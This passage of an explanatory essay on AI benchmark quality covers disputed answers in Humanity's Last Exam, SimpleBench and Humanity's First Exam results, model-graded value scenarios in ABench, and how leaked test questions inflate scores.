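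The organisers responded with their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, in which the original writers could reply to objections. They put expert disagreement at about 18%. If one dissenting expert had been enough to flag a question, the figure would have been 25%, close to FutureHouse's. For the whole public set, they estimated 15.4% from a sample of 200 questions, with a margin of error of about five points.

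Phan and colleagues defend the replies by noting that a reviewer may not know the decades-old paper that supports an answer, and that some questions draw on a contributor's own experiments. These are good reasons not to count every objection as an error, but they also mean that outsiders can't easily check some of the answers, although the organisers had asked for answers that were easy to verify. Besides these audits, the organisers rewarded people for reporting errors and announced HLE-Rolling, a version they would regularly correct and extend.

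In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question and answer, several models made eight attempts at each question, and in-house experts weighed the evidence. They approved 668 questions unchanged. Two independent teams proposed corrections to questions that seemed repairable, and the in-house experts settled on a final version of each. This produced 1,143 revised questions and left 689 uncertain.

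The share of wrong answers may be lower than the almost three quarters of questions that were revised or marked uncertain. Some revisions may have corrected only the written solution, and the team marked questions uncertain if it lacked the expertise to settle them or if the field had no firm standard for a right answer. The effect on scores is better evidence of a problem. Eight models gained an average of 7 to 10 points on the corrected test, and 30 to 40 points on the questions where the original wording or answer had been wrong. These gains may be somewhat inflated, because the team used models' answers as evidence when deciding what to correct.

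The disputes also limit how high a score can go. Live Science reports that human experts score around 90% in their own fields, which is hard to reconcile with the organisers' finding that experts dispute about 15% of the answers.

### Difficulty and brittleness

o1's 8.0% is not evidence of brittleness. Most people would not know where to begin with the hummingbird question, and an ornithologist who could answer it would probably fail the one on Hebrew syllables. *ReasoningWeekly*, which proposes puzzles that need only general knowledge, adds that most people can't check the answers to expert questions or understand why they are hard. HLE measures how much specialist knowledge and reasoning a model has. To find brittleness, a tester needs questions that ordinary people get right.

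SimpleBench is a test of this kind, with more than 200 multiple-choice questions about space, time, social situations and verbal tricks. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, its creators meant the questions to be relatively easy for people but hard for the models of the time. Nine people without special training averaged 83.7%.

| Tested | Score |
|---|---|
| People | 83.7% |
| o1-preview, released in 2024 | 41.7% |
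| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, by November 2025 | 76.4% |
| Claude Fable, by June 2026 | 81.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, by September 2026 | 86.6% |

The November 2025 score comes from an earlier copy of the SimpleBench leaderboard, and the September score comes from a third-party page by Tabbit, which also lists GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5%. Tabbit reports that each person answered 25 randomly chosen questions, for 225 answers in all. The human average therefore has a standard error of at least 2.5 points, so the best models' lead of about three points could easily be due to chance. Even so, the best models have closed the 42-point gap by which o1-preview trailed people.

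SimpleBench averages each model's score over five attempts, which can hide occasional failures on questions the model usually gets right. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) looks for these failures. Its test, which Google DeepMind launched in November 2026, has 544 short tasks in groups of four closely related ones. One task shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

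The team kept an initial task only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. This filter is much weaker than HLE's, which required nearly every model to fail. Reviewers also had to agree that the task was easy to explain, that people could solve it without expertise, and that a leading model's failure would seem absurd.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the tasks correctly on a single attempt, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be consistently right across repeated attempts and related tasks. Small error rates add up, as they do in contrast sets. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get four answers in a row right about 89% of the time (0.97⁴) and 16 in a row about 61%.

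Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across the 18 models tested, so most of the remaining failures differ from the misread sentences that breakers collected in 2017. People would also slip occasionally if they counted coffee mugs or read signs 16 times, so a fair comparison would hold them to the same standard of consistency. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that the company offered $50,000 in a three-week public competition for tasks that leading models still fail.

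Testers can also be wrong about what people find easy. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements* (2026) re-examines a claim that language models lag behind people in understanding very simple statements. It argues that the original work overestimated people and underestimated models, and that people and models both had trouble with questions about what a statement implies.

### Scenarios that test values

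In *ABench*, Yang, Leng and colleagues (2026) use expert-written questions to test value judgements, for which there may be no single correct answer. Ten graduate students in political theory wrote 2,895 questions in Chinese, covering 16 core values such as equality, security and benevolence. Each question gives the model a role and draws it towards a response that conflicts with one of the values. In one, the model has to write a letter for an ageing football captain who wants to force his coach to keep him in the starting team.

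The writer's reference answer takes the place of a correct answer. The language model Doubao-Seed-1.6 turns it into a list of criteria, with weights that add up to 1, and uses them to score each response three times from 0 to 100. If the three scores differ too much, human experts take over the scoring.

Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged about 86 points, well ahead of Kimi-K2-Thinking with 56 and GPT-5.1 with 42. More than half of DeepSeek-V3.2's responses scored zero, meaning they took the wrong position. A model rated the questions in *ABench* for relevance and ingenuity, and people checked some of them. Unlike HLE, *ABench* did not require that models fail a question for it to be included, so the selection did not guarantee low scores.

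Doubao was also one of the 16 models tested, so it graded its own responses. Yang and colleagues had two other models re-score six of the systems on 15% of the questions, and the ranking stayed the same. This shows that the grading does not depend much on the judge, but the reference answers could still be wrong, because the grading criteria come from them.

Other people are most likely to agree with the reference answers where a law settles the question. In one scenario, an official asks a police captain to argue for replacing universal suffrage with security checks on voters, and a good response should recognise that this violates China's constitution. The football letter is more debatable, because many people would see nothing wrong with helping a player argue his case. Most models wrote it as instructed and scored zero. Having a separate group answer the questions would show how widely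 others share the writers' positions. Yang and colleagues describe *ABench* as a regional test of legal and cultural expectations rather than a definition of universal morality, which is the most sensible way to interpret its scores.

### Leaked questions

Once test questions and answers are public, they can end up in training data. If a model has memorised a share m of a test and its accuracy on the rest is a, its score is

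score = m + (1 − m) · a

A model with a true accuracy of 40% would score 46% if it had memorised a tenth of the questions. The studies that reword questions test for this effect.

Faulty questions offer another way to check for leakage. If a model gives an official answer that is wrong, it has either seen that answer or made the same mistake as the question's writer. The models that Zhai and colleagues tested did much better on such questions after correction, so they were not mainly repeating the old answers. Other tests have shown signs of leakage. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, a page about a public set of factual questions, names Qwen3-Max-Instruct as a model probably trained on the set.

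HLE's organisers hold back a private set of questions, which they use periodically to check for overfitting, according to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)*. An overfitted model would score higher on the public questions than on the private ones. This comparison works only if the two sets are equally difficult. With 500 private questions and scores near 50%, a gap of less than about five points could be due to chance. Testing a commercial model also usually means sending the private questions to its developer's servers, which makes them less secure each time.

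Replacing questions avoids this problem but makes scores from different years harder to compare, as with Dynabench. If HLE-Rolling selects new questions by testing them on current models, it will become harder as those models improve, and a model's score could fall without any change in its ability. Keeping questions secret also prevents outsiders from correcting them. FutureHouse could find the errors in HLE's chemistry and biology answers because the organisers had published those answers.
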